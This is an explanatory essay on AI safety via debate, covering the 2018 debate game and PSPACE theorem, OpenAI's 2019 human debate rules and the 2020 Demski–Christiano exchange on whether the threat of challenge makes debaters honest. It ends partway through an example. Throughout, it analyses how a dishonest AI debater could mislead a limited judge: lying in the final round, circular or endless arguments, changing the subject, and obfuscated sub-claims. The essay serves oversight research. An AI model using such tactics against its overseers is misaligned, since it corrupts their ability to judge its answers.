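# Does the threat of later challenge make AI debaters justify their claims honestly?

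## What AI debate is and where the argument comes from

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question. A judge, either a human or a weaker AI model standing in for one, reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who later ran experiments on debate there, told Daniel Filan in an interview (2021) that Geoffrey Irving came up with it while working with Paul Christiano.

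One way to teach an AI system what people want is to ask people, during training, which of its outputs are good. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares training when they can't to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The likely result is lazy, incorrect physics. *Writeup* also mentions a system in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip human raters saw.

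The difficulty grows with the size of the task. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole study in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one, and even an expert would find it hard to judge the finished work directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether a limited overseer, using far fewer resources, can evaluate and steer a more capable system.

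Debate rewards a second system for finding the faults. A reader who would never have spotted the subgroup trick may well understand it once the second system points it out. But the second system can also be wrong or lying, so the two systems take turns replying to each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement for general readers, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

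### The game of 2018

The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads everything and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

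Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided against it because nobody can define honesty in advance, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. Once training is over, users can skip the debate and just take an answer.

Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt sure, the judge might choose Bali without hearing about the passport problem, or Alaska without hearing about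 the expedited service.

The debaters in this exchange don't list everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The debate stays short because it follows one path through a huge tree of possible points and replies. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if strong debaters chose it. Barnes similarly told Filan that a judge can learn little from a single transcript unless the losing debater was really raising the criticisms that mattered. The case for debate therefore depends on what training does to the debaters.

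Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Replace the human with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice, who moves first, can win the debate on question *q* exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until *H* rules for her. Without an opponent, the same kind of judge can check only problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a short proof. With perfect play and polynomially many statements, debate reaches every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

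For example, Alice states how many primes lie below 2ⁿ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob identifies a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After n splits, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty splits. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones lack.

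For human judges and real questions, the argument for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself, will find such an equilibrium and stay near it. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that no theory guarantees this.

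The first evidence for the central claim was modest. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as judge. The judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels of an image. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% otherwise. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel and did not justify their claims, so the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence more than false argument.

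An informal game between people comes closer. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge during the game. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it hidden, the judge can believe Alice. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won, but they give no counts. Christiano's later argument is much the same, with sub-claims in place of pixels.

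### The rules OpenAI's team used in 2019

The next experiments also used people as debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) had recommended this, arguing that the questions about human judges were urgent and that AI systems could not yet hold such debates. Barnes and colleagues took short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

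Free conversation fell short of that, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, ask a new one to gain time, or steer the talk away from the weak part of the argument. The honest debater often knew where the flaw was but could not make it decide the debate. This is a problem for the central claim, because a debater who can change the subject can get away with a lie that is easy to refute in principle.

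So the team wrote rules that force the debate onto one point. A round opens with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. Both debaters write their justifications at the same time, each as an argument of two to four sub-claims. Each then writes objections to the other's sub-claims, or to the step from the sub-claims to the conclusion. A debater facing an objection can concede it, which makes it part of that debater's own argument, or challenge it, which in effect stakes the game on the objection being wrong.

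If any objections are challenged, one becomes the sole subject of a new round. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. The depth of the debate is the number of further rounds available, and it falls by one with each new round. At depth 0, or earlier if no challenged objection remains, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins that last round wins the debate. The earlier rounds serve only as context, so a debater can make several good points and still lose because of one bad one.

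Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a small version of the prime-counting game. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. They then dispute the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts five primes and the honest one four, and next the numbers above 5 and up to 10, where they count two and one. The judge now has five numbers to check, and only 7 is prime. The word "between" leaves some room for evasion about where the interval begins, which the honest debater removes by cross-examination, questioning a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds.

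In these rules, "challenge" means refusing to concede an objection. In Christiano's argument, the word has a broader meaning: disputing one of the opponent's sub-claims or inferences, which then becomes the subject of the next round.

### The exchange of July 2020

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 July 2020, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2020) asked what the human judge is supposed to do. Demski imagined a judge who can add two numbers but no more, and a debate about the sum of a long list. A debater is meant to state the sum of each half, so that the opponent can attack a false one. Demski questioned why a debater would offer those sums. In a mock dialogue, the first debater refuses to, because the judge already trusts it more for having answered first, when it could pick the true answer, and every further statement gives the opponent one more thing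 to attack.

Having the judge vote for the more likely answer does not fix this. If the judge trusts neither debater, the sums of the halves are just more unverified claims. If the judge trusts the first debater, the judge will give little weight to the second's objections. Catching one debater in a lie also doesn't show that the other is right, especially midway through training, when both may sometimes lie.

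Christiano replied the next day, first offering instructions for the judge that vary with the remaining depth of the debate. Demski questioned whether debaters really have an incentive to justify their assertions, and whether they have an incentive to make those justifications honest. He also questioned whether a human should trust a justification at all when nobody can fully verify it, given that one of the debaters is probably lying.

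Christiano argued that debaters will justify their claims because a debater who gives a justification beats one who neither gives a justification nor challenges the other's. He expected the opponent's opportunity to challenge to make those justifications honest over time. In his account, "initially making a dishonest justification may be totally fine", but the other player will eventually learn to challenge it, and from then on a debater has to be honest to defend what it said. He claimed much less about trust, calling it an open question how much a debate of a given depth can justify.

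The argument about honesty first appeared as two sentences in a comment thread. It sketches the incentives and depends on rules that the comment does not state. When Demski asked for them, Christiano pointed to the 2019 experiments. In those, if the debaters disagree about Y during a debate about X, they start a new debate about Y with one fewer round, and the verdict on Y decides the outcome. He added that newer, unpublished rules would return to X afterwards and penalize any debater who had made an untenable claim about it.

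Demski found the 2019 rules helpful but not fully satisfying. In a December 2020 follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski still called it strange for a judge to treat a debater's claims about a large computation as true until somebody refutes them. Demski preferred to think of a judge who weighs each claim on its merits, and accepted that debate with such a judge might settle a smaller class of problems.

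### "Early" in training and "early" in a debate

Christiano almost certainly used "initially" to mean the start of training rather than the opening rounds of a single debate. He wrote that the opponent "will learn" to challenge, and models in this setting learn over many debates, as wins and losses change them. Earlier in the same thread, he had warned that judges cannot assume unchallenged statements are defensible "at the beginning of training".

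The distinction matters because the two readings lead to opposite predictions. A false justification is safest early in training, when the opponent has not yet learned how to respond to it, but most exposed early in a debate, when the most rounds remain in which to refute it.

In the example of the false claim of nine primes, an untrained opponent may object to the wrong half of the range, or to nothing, and the claim wins however many rounds are left. A well-trained opponent objects to the half with the false count, and the claim loses if enough rounds remain to narrow the range to something the judge can count. If the false count first appears in the last round, even a perfect opponent can only object and hope that the judge sees the problem unaided. Training the debaters more does not add rounds, so Christiano's argument requires enough rounds after a false claim to expose it, as well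 as a well-trained opponent.

The 2018 theorem helps with only part of this, because it describes what perfect players can establish before a limited judge but leaves open whether training produces such players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any study of scalable oversight. That seems right for Christiano's argument, because a challenge can't deter a dishonest debater if the opponent never learns to make it.

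## The argument premise by premise

### How the judge decides

Christiano's instructions for the judge depend on how many rounds of challenge remain. At depth 0, when none remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters said. At depth N+1, if neither debater challenges anything, the judge answers as if each debater could have defended each of its statements in a further debate of depth N. If a debater challenges a statement, the next round is about that statement alone, as in OpenAI's 2019 rules.

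The assumption rests on the threat of a challenge that was never made. An opponent that could have beaten a statement in the remaining rounds had a reason to challenge it, so its silence is some evidence that it couldn't. This evidence gets weaker as the rounds run out, and Christiano wrote that with no time left, the silence means nothing. He added that even at the end of training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win a depth-N debate by a significant margin.

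Demski's example of a judge who can add only two numbers shows why debaters benefit from justifying their claims under this rule. The list 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1, 8 sums to 36, and a debater justifies a total by stating the sum of each half. For simplicity, assume that each split and the challenge to it together take one round, and that at depth 0 the judge sees only the disputed sum. Then a debate of depth 0 can settle a dispute about two numbers, depth 1 about four, and depth 2 about all eight.

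At depth 2, one debater says 36, because the first four numbers make 17 and the last four make 19. The other says 37 and gives no reason. Neither challenges anything, so the judge assumes that every statement could have survived a depth-1 debate. The judge can therefore trust 17 and 19, since a depth-1 debate would have exposed a false sum of four numbers. The assumption doesn't support 37, though, because a depth-1 debate about eight numbers ends in a dispute about four, which the judge can't settle, so 36 and 37 would both have survived it. The judge adds 17 and 19 and picks 36.

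In Christiano's more general version, a good debater at depth T+1 makes statements that it could justify at depth T against any rival statement with different implications, and the judge more or less ignores a statement if a conflicting one could be defended equally well. In practice, OpenAI's team told judges only to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. The debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the remaining rounds then usually won.

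But the same arithmetic helps a liar whose opponent doesn't challenge the justification. If the liar says the answer is 37 because the two parts are 17 and 20, and the opponent just answers 36, the judge adds 17 and 20 and picks 37. The rule rewards justifications whether or not they are true, so any pressure towards honesty has to come from the challenge.

### Six premises

Christiano didn't list what his argument needs. Spelled out, it has six premises:

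1. Justifying pays: a debater that supports its claim beats one that neither supports its own claim nor challenges the other's.
2. Enough depth remains to narrow the dispute to something the judge can settle.
3. Challenging pays: the opponent does better by disputing a false sub-claim than by conceding it or arguing about something else.
4. The opponent can find the flaw, which means knowing which sub-claim or inference to dispute as well as suspecting that something is wrong.
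5. The judge recognises the flaw once the debate has isolated it.
6. Training teaches the opponent to make the challenge, and teaches the debater to stop offering justifications that lose to it.

The premises about depth, reward, the opponent's ability and the judge all have to hold in the same debate. An opponent that spots a false sub-claim when no rounds are left can do little to challenge it, and extra rounds don't help it much if it can't tell which of forty sub-claims is false.

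Without the premise about training, the other premises support only the equilibrium claim that a dishonest justification loses to an opponent who plays optimally. The learning claim is that training produces such an opponent and that the debater facing it then becomes honest. Christiano's comment is a learning claim, since it is about what the other player will eventually learn. Most of the theory behind debate supports only the equilibrium claim.

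Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. They knew that this could be false, but argued that it makes no difference to optimal play. If the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is optimal, whatever the judge does when both debaters lie. The instruction could still affect training, because debates between two liars may be much of what the models learn from at first. They left this question unresolved.

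Nearly perfect play also differs from perfect play. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge. They called this hope "far from a solid argument" and treated it as separate from the question of whether training can get close to perfect play.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes a simple game that shows how learning can fail even when a winning honest strategy exists. In each round, a proposer answers the same yes-or-no question and gives one of two arguments, and a responder replies. One argument is sound and leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the reply. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge adopts the answer that the responder supports. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after a loss.

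Suppose the responder always supports the proposer's answer. One time in four, the proposer starts with the false answer and the unsound argument. It wins with them, so it repeats them in every later round. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least a quarter of the number of rounds. If the responder always opposes the proposer's answer instead, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 in total.

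The agreeable responder is playing optimally by the standard criterion of worst-case performance, because a perfect proposer would beat any responder in every round. This failure looks less likely in self-play, where a responder would win more often by opposing false answers and training would reward it for doing so. Still, the opponent in Christiano's argument has to learn to beat the flawed debater it faces, and playing optimally against a perfect debater doesn't guarantee that.

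### A false sum, followed to the end

Now suppose the dishonest debater justifies its answer and faces an opponent that challenges it. The debate starts at depth 2. The dishonest debater says the answer is 37, because the first four numbers add up to 17 and the last four add up to 20. The judge can confirm that 17 and 20 make 37, so the error isn't visible yet. The honest debater knows that the last four numbers add up to 19, and challenges the 20.

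At depth 1, the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that 4, 6, 1 and 8 add up to 20. It says that 4 and 6 make 10, and that 1 and 8 make 10. The honest debater challenges the second sum. At depth 0, the judge adds 1 and 8, gets 9, and rules against the dishonest debater.

Splitting the numbers differently would not have helped the liar. If it had said 18 and 19 at the start, the sum for the first half would have been false. If it had given the true sums, 17 and 19, it would have had to claim that they make 37, which the judge can check with one addition. If it had defended the 20 as 5 and 15, both sums would have been false, and the honest debater could have challenged either one. Whenever the two sums add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, so the error passes to a shorter list.

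The judge's one relevant addition shows that 37 is wrong, but not that 36 is right. To accept 36, the judge has to reason that the other debater would have attacked it and won if it were false, which again depends on the assumption about what debaters could have defended.

Doubling the list adds one challenge. A list of 1,024 numbers takes nine challenges, and a list of about a million takes nineteen. A participant in the discussion under *AI safety via market making* used sums to compare debate with that post's proposal, in which one model predicts what a human will end up believing and another looks for arguments that change the human's mind. In debate, the transcript grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but a judge with no reason to trust claims about half the list needs a transcript that grows in proportion to the list.

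Sums are close to the best case for debate, though. Irving and colleagues wrote that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. They weren't sure it gives the right result in general. Someone deciding whether to trust a medical study, for example, has no agreed way to add up its strengths and weaknesses.

### Why honesty wins in the ideal game

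The example generalises by induction. A claim has height h if h challenges are enough to reduce any dispute about it to one the judge can settle unaided. In the example, a sum of two numbers has height 0, a sum of four has height 1 and a sum of eight has height 2. The induction uses four assumptions: the debaters know which claims are true, the judge always decides correctly at height 0, the judge can check each inference, and a debater may support a claim only with claims of lower height.

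At height 0, the truthful debater wins because the judge decides correctly. For the inductive step, we assume that the truthful debater wins every dispute of height N or less, given at least that many rounds, and we consider a claim of height N+1.

- If the claim is false, its justification contains a false sub-claim or a bad inference, since true sub-claims and a good inference would make the claim true. The honest opponent challenges the faulty part, which has height N at most, and wins.
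- If the claim is true, the honest debater supports it with true sub-claims and a good inference. Whatever the opponent challenges, the honest debater is again on the side of the truth in a dispute of height N at most, and wins.

So a debater on either side of the dispute does best by being honest, whatever the other debater does. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, which is a stronger property than being part of an equilibrium.

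The sub-claims don't all have to be essential to the conclusion. Li and colleagues allow any agreed rule for combining them, as long as true answers to the sub-questions produce a true answer to the main one. Suppose a claim counts as true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the claim is false, a debater who says that 50 papers meet this test has misdescribed at least one of them. The opponent has to find that paper, and the induction assumes without argument that the opponent can.

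One flaw is enough for a debater to lose. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating between people, where a speaker is penalised for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. For evidence that is only probable, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed this reasoning with Demski under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* and separated what it requires of people from what it requires of the debaters. A suitable tree of sub-claims has to exist, and a person has to be able to check each step without accepting a wrong answer on the basis of right sub-answers. The debaters have to come up with the tree. Iterated amplification, a related training method, demands more of people because they have to break the question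 down themselves.

Shah also worked out that honesty is the only equilibrium if every line of argument runs out before the debate does, because the honest debater then eventually makes a point with no convincing answer. If every argument has a defeater (a reply that convinces the judge that the argument fails), dishonest equilibria also exist, and whoever speaks last may win. Shah argued that in this worst case, no way of scoring by the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing within the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

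The argument depends heavily on the restriction to sub-claims of lower height. Halving a list always produces shorter lists, but most arguments have no such measure of simplicity, and the dishonest debater chooses its own sub-claims, which may be circular. The discussion under *AI safety via market making* includes a small circular argument in which 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. Each equation follows from the other, but both are false. A debater can point out a circle that fits within the transcript, but the debate may end before a longer one closes. Christiano thought that circular arguments would seldom persuade a judge anyway, because the judge would be very uncertain at the bottom of the argument, and that uncertainty should carry back up to the original claim.

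### The theorem of 2018 in plain words

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem describes how much debate could settle if both debaters played perfectly. A judge who hears only one debater can check a solution, such as a completed timetable. If an opponent can reply, the judge can also test claims that an option is the best available. In the holiday example, a judge who can rank any two destinations needs to hear only two statements, because the opponent wins by naming a better place if one exists.

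Each further turn allows harder questions, up to the limit of PSPACE. One question in that class is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of moves. Nobody can search the whole tree of possible games, but two perfect players could answer the question by playing one game, which a novice could score. The proof of the theorem is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can take the form of a game like this.

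According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judging procedure that makes optimal debate give the right answer, but the procedure can differ from problem to problem. The theorem does not show whether a person's judgement works like one of those procedures, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge would need to look at very little of such a debate. For any problem that debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs to make to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The result uses a form of cross-examination in which one debater carries out a computation and the judge checks a single step. This saves human time but doesn't make the debaters' job any easier.

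Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 result requires the second debater to determine which of the first debater's sub-claims are false, and that this may take far more computation than making them up. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

### Three judging rules that Demski rejected

Debaters in the ideal game have to break their claims down, but real rules have to give them a reason to do so. Before Christiano replied, Demski had considered three ways of judging and decided that none of them properly gave debaters that reason.

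The most natural way to judge a debate is for judges to give their honest opinion. Demski compared this with school debating, where judges who voted for the side they agreed with would seldom reward a good argument, because the topics are familiar and a single debate rarely changes anyone's mind. An AI debater could likewise argue much better than before and get no reward, because the verdict stayed the same.

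Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the thread, defended honest judging and suggested making up for the missing feedback with other data, for instance by first training the system on human debates. Kosoy also imagined yes-or-no questions with one debater assigned to each side, so that the judge has no reason to trust one debater more. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem. But Kosoy had in mind answers that a person can fully follow once they are explained, while Christiano wanted debate to establish answers too large for that. Christiano saw honest judging as the eventual result of debate. If debate works and the judge knows it, following the rules and giving an honest opinion eventually lead to the same verdict.

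Demski's second candidate was the school debate convention that a claim stands unless somebody refutes it, and a refutation stands unless somebody refutes that. This rewards justification, but Demski dismissed it because it also rewards any statement made too late for a reply. Christiano's rule looks similar, and Demski suspected it was the same, but Christiano's judge relies less on the presumption that unrefuted claims stand as the rounds run out, and at depth 0 presumes nothing. If a debater then says X because of Y and Z, the judge should accept it only if Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident.

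Under the last candidate rule, the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing an argument from the opponent that the judge can check. If nobody says anything false, the judge gives an honest opinion. Demski liked this rule at first because it seemed to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer. But the judge can't check the sum of a long list, and the rule gives the judge no reason to accept a sum just because nobody disputed it. A false total for the whole list therefore carries no penalty, while each further statement adds to the debater's risk of being caught.

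### The debater who won't explain

In Demski's mock dialogue, the first debater wins while refusing to give evidence. It says that the numbers add up to 92. The other debater says that the sum is 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second half. The first debater calls this a lie but won't say where the lie is, relying on the judge's trust in whoever answered first. It adds that the debate is too short to add up all the numbers, so the other debater's evidence could never win on its merits.

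Under Christiano's rule, the first debater would lose if the second debater could defend its sums in the remaining rounds. The first debater hasn't challenged the 50 or the 41, so the judge assumes that both are defensible, adds them and picks 91. Calling the whole argument a lie doesn't help. To stop the judge from relying on the two sums, the first debater has to dispute one of them, which starts a new debate about half the list, with one fewer round and the same choice to make. A short debate no longer protects the first debater either, because the judge never needs to add up the whole list.

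The rule deals less well with the first debater's other excuse. A judge who expects the first answer to be right may not follow the rule when the second debater has the better justification. This problem calls for a change to the format, and Demski suggested hiding from the judge which debater answered first. In the 2019 rules, both debaters write their arguments at the same time.

Two debaters who both refuse to explain would also leave the judge with no basis for choosing between them. In the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, one participant describes a version of OpenAI's procedure that partly addresses this by deducting from debaters' scores when they extend the debate. The judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it. A debater with a real argument for a disputed claim has reason to give up some of its score for another round, because it expects to reach something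 the judge will accept. A debater with a circular argument keeps losing score without ever reaching that point. If neither debater starts another round, though, the judge still has two unsupported answers.

Demski's deeper worry was that the judge has no good reason to believe the 50 and the 41, which nobody has defended. That is true early in training, when the opponent may be silent only because it hasn't learned to object. But the incentive to justify doesn't depend on the judge's assumption being true. If judges follow the rule from the start, explained answers beat unexplained ones, so debaters have a reason to offer sub-claims that an opponent can later learn to attack. Until the opponent learns to do so, judges will reward false explanations along with true ones.

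## How much debate remains: depth limits and the final round

A challenge deters a false statement only while enough rounds remain for the challenge to succeed. In the July 2020 exchange, Demski asked Christiano whether the debaters know in advance how long the debate will be. Christiano said they do, and Demski couldn't see why anyone would want to tell them.

Demski reasoned backwards from the end of the debate. Nobody can reply to the last statement, so a debater can use it to make any claim that the judge won't reject unaided. The statement before it faces one reply, so it can be any claim that one reply can't convincingly refute, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier statement. A debater can therefore safely make a false claim whenever exposing it would take more rounds than remain.

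How much this matters depends on the claim. In the number-adding example, a false sum of four numbers takes one challenge to expose, so a debater can safely lie about it only at depth 0. A false sum of 1,024 numbers takes nine challenges, so a debater can safely lie about it at any depth up to eight.

### Stopping at random

Demski proposed ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping before every new round. The expected number of further rounds then stays the same however long the debate has lasted, and no statement is safe from challenge merely because it comes late. If the chance of stopping is p, the expected number is (1 − p)/p, so a 10% chance gives nine further rounds on average and a 25% chance gives three.

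The average number of further rounds is a poor guide to whether a particular lie will be exposed, because the chance of getting at least k further rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 10% chance of stopping after each round, the debate has only a 39% chance of lasting the nine rounds needed to expose a false sum of 1,024 numbers. For a list of about a million numbers, which takes nineteen challenges, the chance is 14%. Giving the honest debater a 90% chance of getting all nineteen would require lowering the chance of stopping to about 0.55%, which means an average of 180 further rounds, compared with nineteen under a fixed limit.

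With random stopping, every statement also has a chance p of going unanswered, even if a single reply would refute it. Demski used random stopping again in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* and had to design the scoring to account for this problem.

Christiano seems to have rejected random stopping, writing that a debate run this way "really doesn't seem to work". He didn't explain why, but his instructions for the judge suggest a reason. A claim about half a list needs one fewer challenge than a claim about the whole list, so a known depth that falls by one each round exactly matches the number of challenges needed. With random stopping, a dispute about two numbers has the same expected length as a dispute about a million. Even for the list of eight numbers, which needs two challenges, a 25% chance of stopping each round would end the debate too early 44% of the time.

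### What the judge can conclude when time is short

Christiano's rule already gives the last statement less weight, because at depth 0 the judge presumes nothing and relies on prior belief. If a debater asserts X with support that the judge can't check, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". A debater can still end with a bold lie, but the judge will believe an unsupported claim little more than they would have anyway.

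Barnes and colleagues also had judges infer less at depth 0. If rounds remained and the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume that each objection would more likely than not have won a further debate, and that no other obvious objection would have succeeded. At depth 0, the judge made neither assumption. The team was fairly sure that even this was not quite the right way to update. What a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

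Suppose one debater defends the false total of 37 as 17 + 20, and the honest debater, who says 36, challenges the 20. One more challenge would show that the 20 should be 19. If the debate ends before then, the judge has to check a sum of four numbers, which they can't do unaided.

Both debaters accept 17 for the first half, so the judge still knows that, if at least one of them is honest, 17 is right and the total is either 36 or 37. Prior knowledge also rules out larger lies. If the judge knows that every number on the list is a single digit, it can reject a claim of 40 for the second half, because four single digits add up to at most 36. But it has no reason to prefer 19 to 20. If it guesses, the liar wins half the time, whereas with one more round the liar would always have lost.

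So falling back on prior belief removes the reward for absurd claims but leaves much of the reward for plausible ones. It also hurts an honest debater whose true answer sounds unlikely, because at depth 0 that answer gets no more credit than a false one that sounds equally unlikely.

### Circular and endless arguments

A dishonest debater can keep the judge from reaching a checkable claim by arguing in a circle until the debate ends. Demski pointed out that the debater can also support each claim with a new one indefinitely, or give a finite argument whose flaw lies deeper than the depth limit. The opponent may then challenge a claim in every round and still have nothing checkable to show the judge at the end.

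Christiano expected the judge's uncertainty about the lowest claims to weaken such arguments. For example, suppose every claim rests on two others and the judge gives each claim at the bottom an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all the bottom claims are true is 81% with one level of support (two claims), 66% with two levels (four claims) and 43% with three levels (eight claims). But an honest argument cut off at the same level gives the same figures, so the uncertainty hurts the liar more only if the honest debater can reach checkable claims before the debate ends.

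A later exchange under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* was about this condition. OpenAI's newer rules were meant to select answers that no rival could beat after D steps of debate. Demski objected that an answer could pass this test for every D and still be dishonest, if the argument for it never reached the bottom. A member of the debate team, apparently Barnes, replied that this is a problem only when no answer has an argument that reaches the bottom in fewer than D steps. An answer that has such an argument beats those whose arguments need more steps. This reply narrows Demski's worry considerably, but the worry remains for questions that need long arguments, which are among the questions people would most want help with.

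Debaters can also keep a debate from finishing by repeating themselves. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano write that if the debater who picks the next topic is chosen at random, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets to choose. Their remedy is similar to the deduction for extending a debate. Whoever chooses the topic loses a small part of its score, and the debate ends if neither debater accepts the deduction. A debater that would otherwise lose may still accept it.

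A limit on the number of rounds does little to keep a debate short if each round can be longer than the last. One commenter on Demski's essay imagined a debate in which the opening argument takes ten minutes and each reply takes twice as long as the statement before it. Ten statements would take about 170 hours. The 2019 rules prevented this by capping each debater's argument at 250 characters per round. But the cap left debaters little room to explain unfamiliar concepts, and a dishonest debater could exploit the resulting ambiguity.

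### A checkable tree, and Shah's proof

Shah's condition that a suitable tree of sub-claims exists is called weak factored cognition. It requires every question with a correct answer to have a tree in which a person can verify each answer at the tips, and each answer higher up given those directly below it. Shah added that the tree should be finite, though it can still be far too large for anyone to read.

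Shah used this assumption to prove that an honest first player always wins a debate of unlimited length. The proof resembles the induction on height. The opponent has to concede or dispute one of the honest player's sub-answers, and each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree until it reaches a tip that the judge can verify.

If both players answer at the same time, a similar argument shows that an honest player has at least an even chance of winning. Neither player can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium in this case too.

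The proof allows trees of any height because it allows debates of any length. For the proof to cover every question in a debate of N rounds, every question would need a tree at most N levels deep, and Shah wrote that this is presumably false. With limited rounds, the proof shows only that honesty wins on questions whose trees fit within the debate. Nobody knows in advance which questions those are, except in special cases such as adding a list of numbers.

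Demski doubted the assumption even for unlimited debates. If Plato ate fish for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, then "fish" is the true answer to a question about that lunch, but no argument available today could establish it. Shah replied that the correct answer should mean the one people would want from an AI system if they knew everything the system knows. Here, that would be that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, or a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. The honest debater can challenge anyone who disagrees to justify a better answer, and they won't be able to. Under this definition, the example no longer counts against the assumption, but the answer debate is meant to produce is the best-supported one, which may not be true.

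Demski preferred to rely on flaws that a single reply can expose. For example, an opponent can refute a claim about the length of a travelling salesman's route by pointing to one wrong distance. Demski suggested training debaters until they are reliable on such questions, then freezing them and letting the judge consult them while the next debaters train. This would let debates settle more questions without adding rounds. In the number-adding example, a judge with a helper that reliably adds four numbers needs one challenge, instead of two, to settle a dispute about the sum of eight.

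The debate team member objected that a judge who consults such helpers is again trusting claims lower down in the debate, which Demski had wanted to avoid. Demski answered that the helpers would have become trustworthy at an earlier stage of training, so the judge would not have to trust them from the start. That answer seems right if the earlier stage works, but Demski admitted having no training procedure that guarantees that it will.

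### A rival argument in place of a challenge

Shah's proof also assumes that the opponent disputes one of the honest player's sub-answers. Demski gave a counterexample in which the opponent builds its own argument instead. For example, a judge might only be able to add or subtract 1. The honest player says that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The judge can check all three steps. The opponent says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than 2 + 3.

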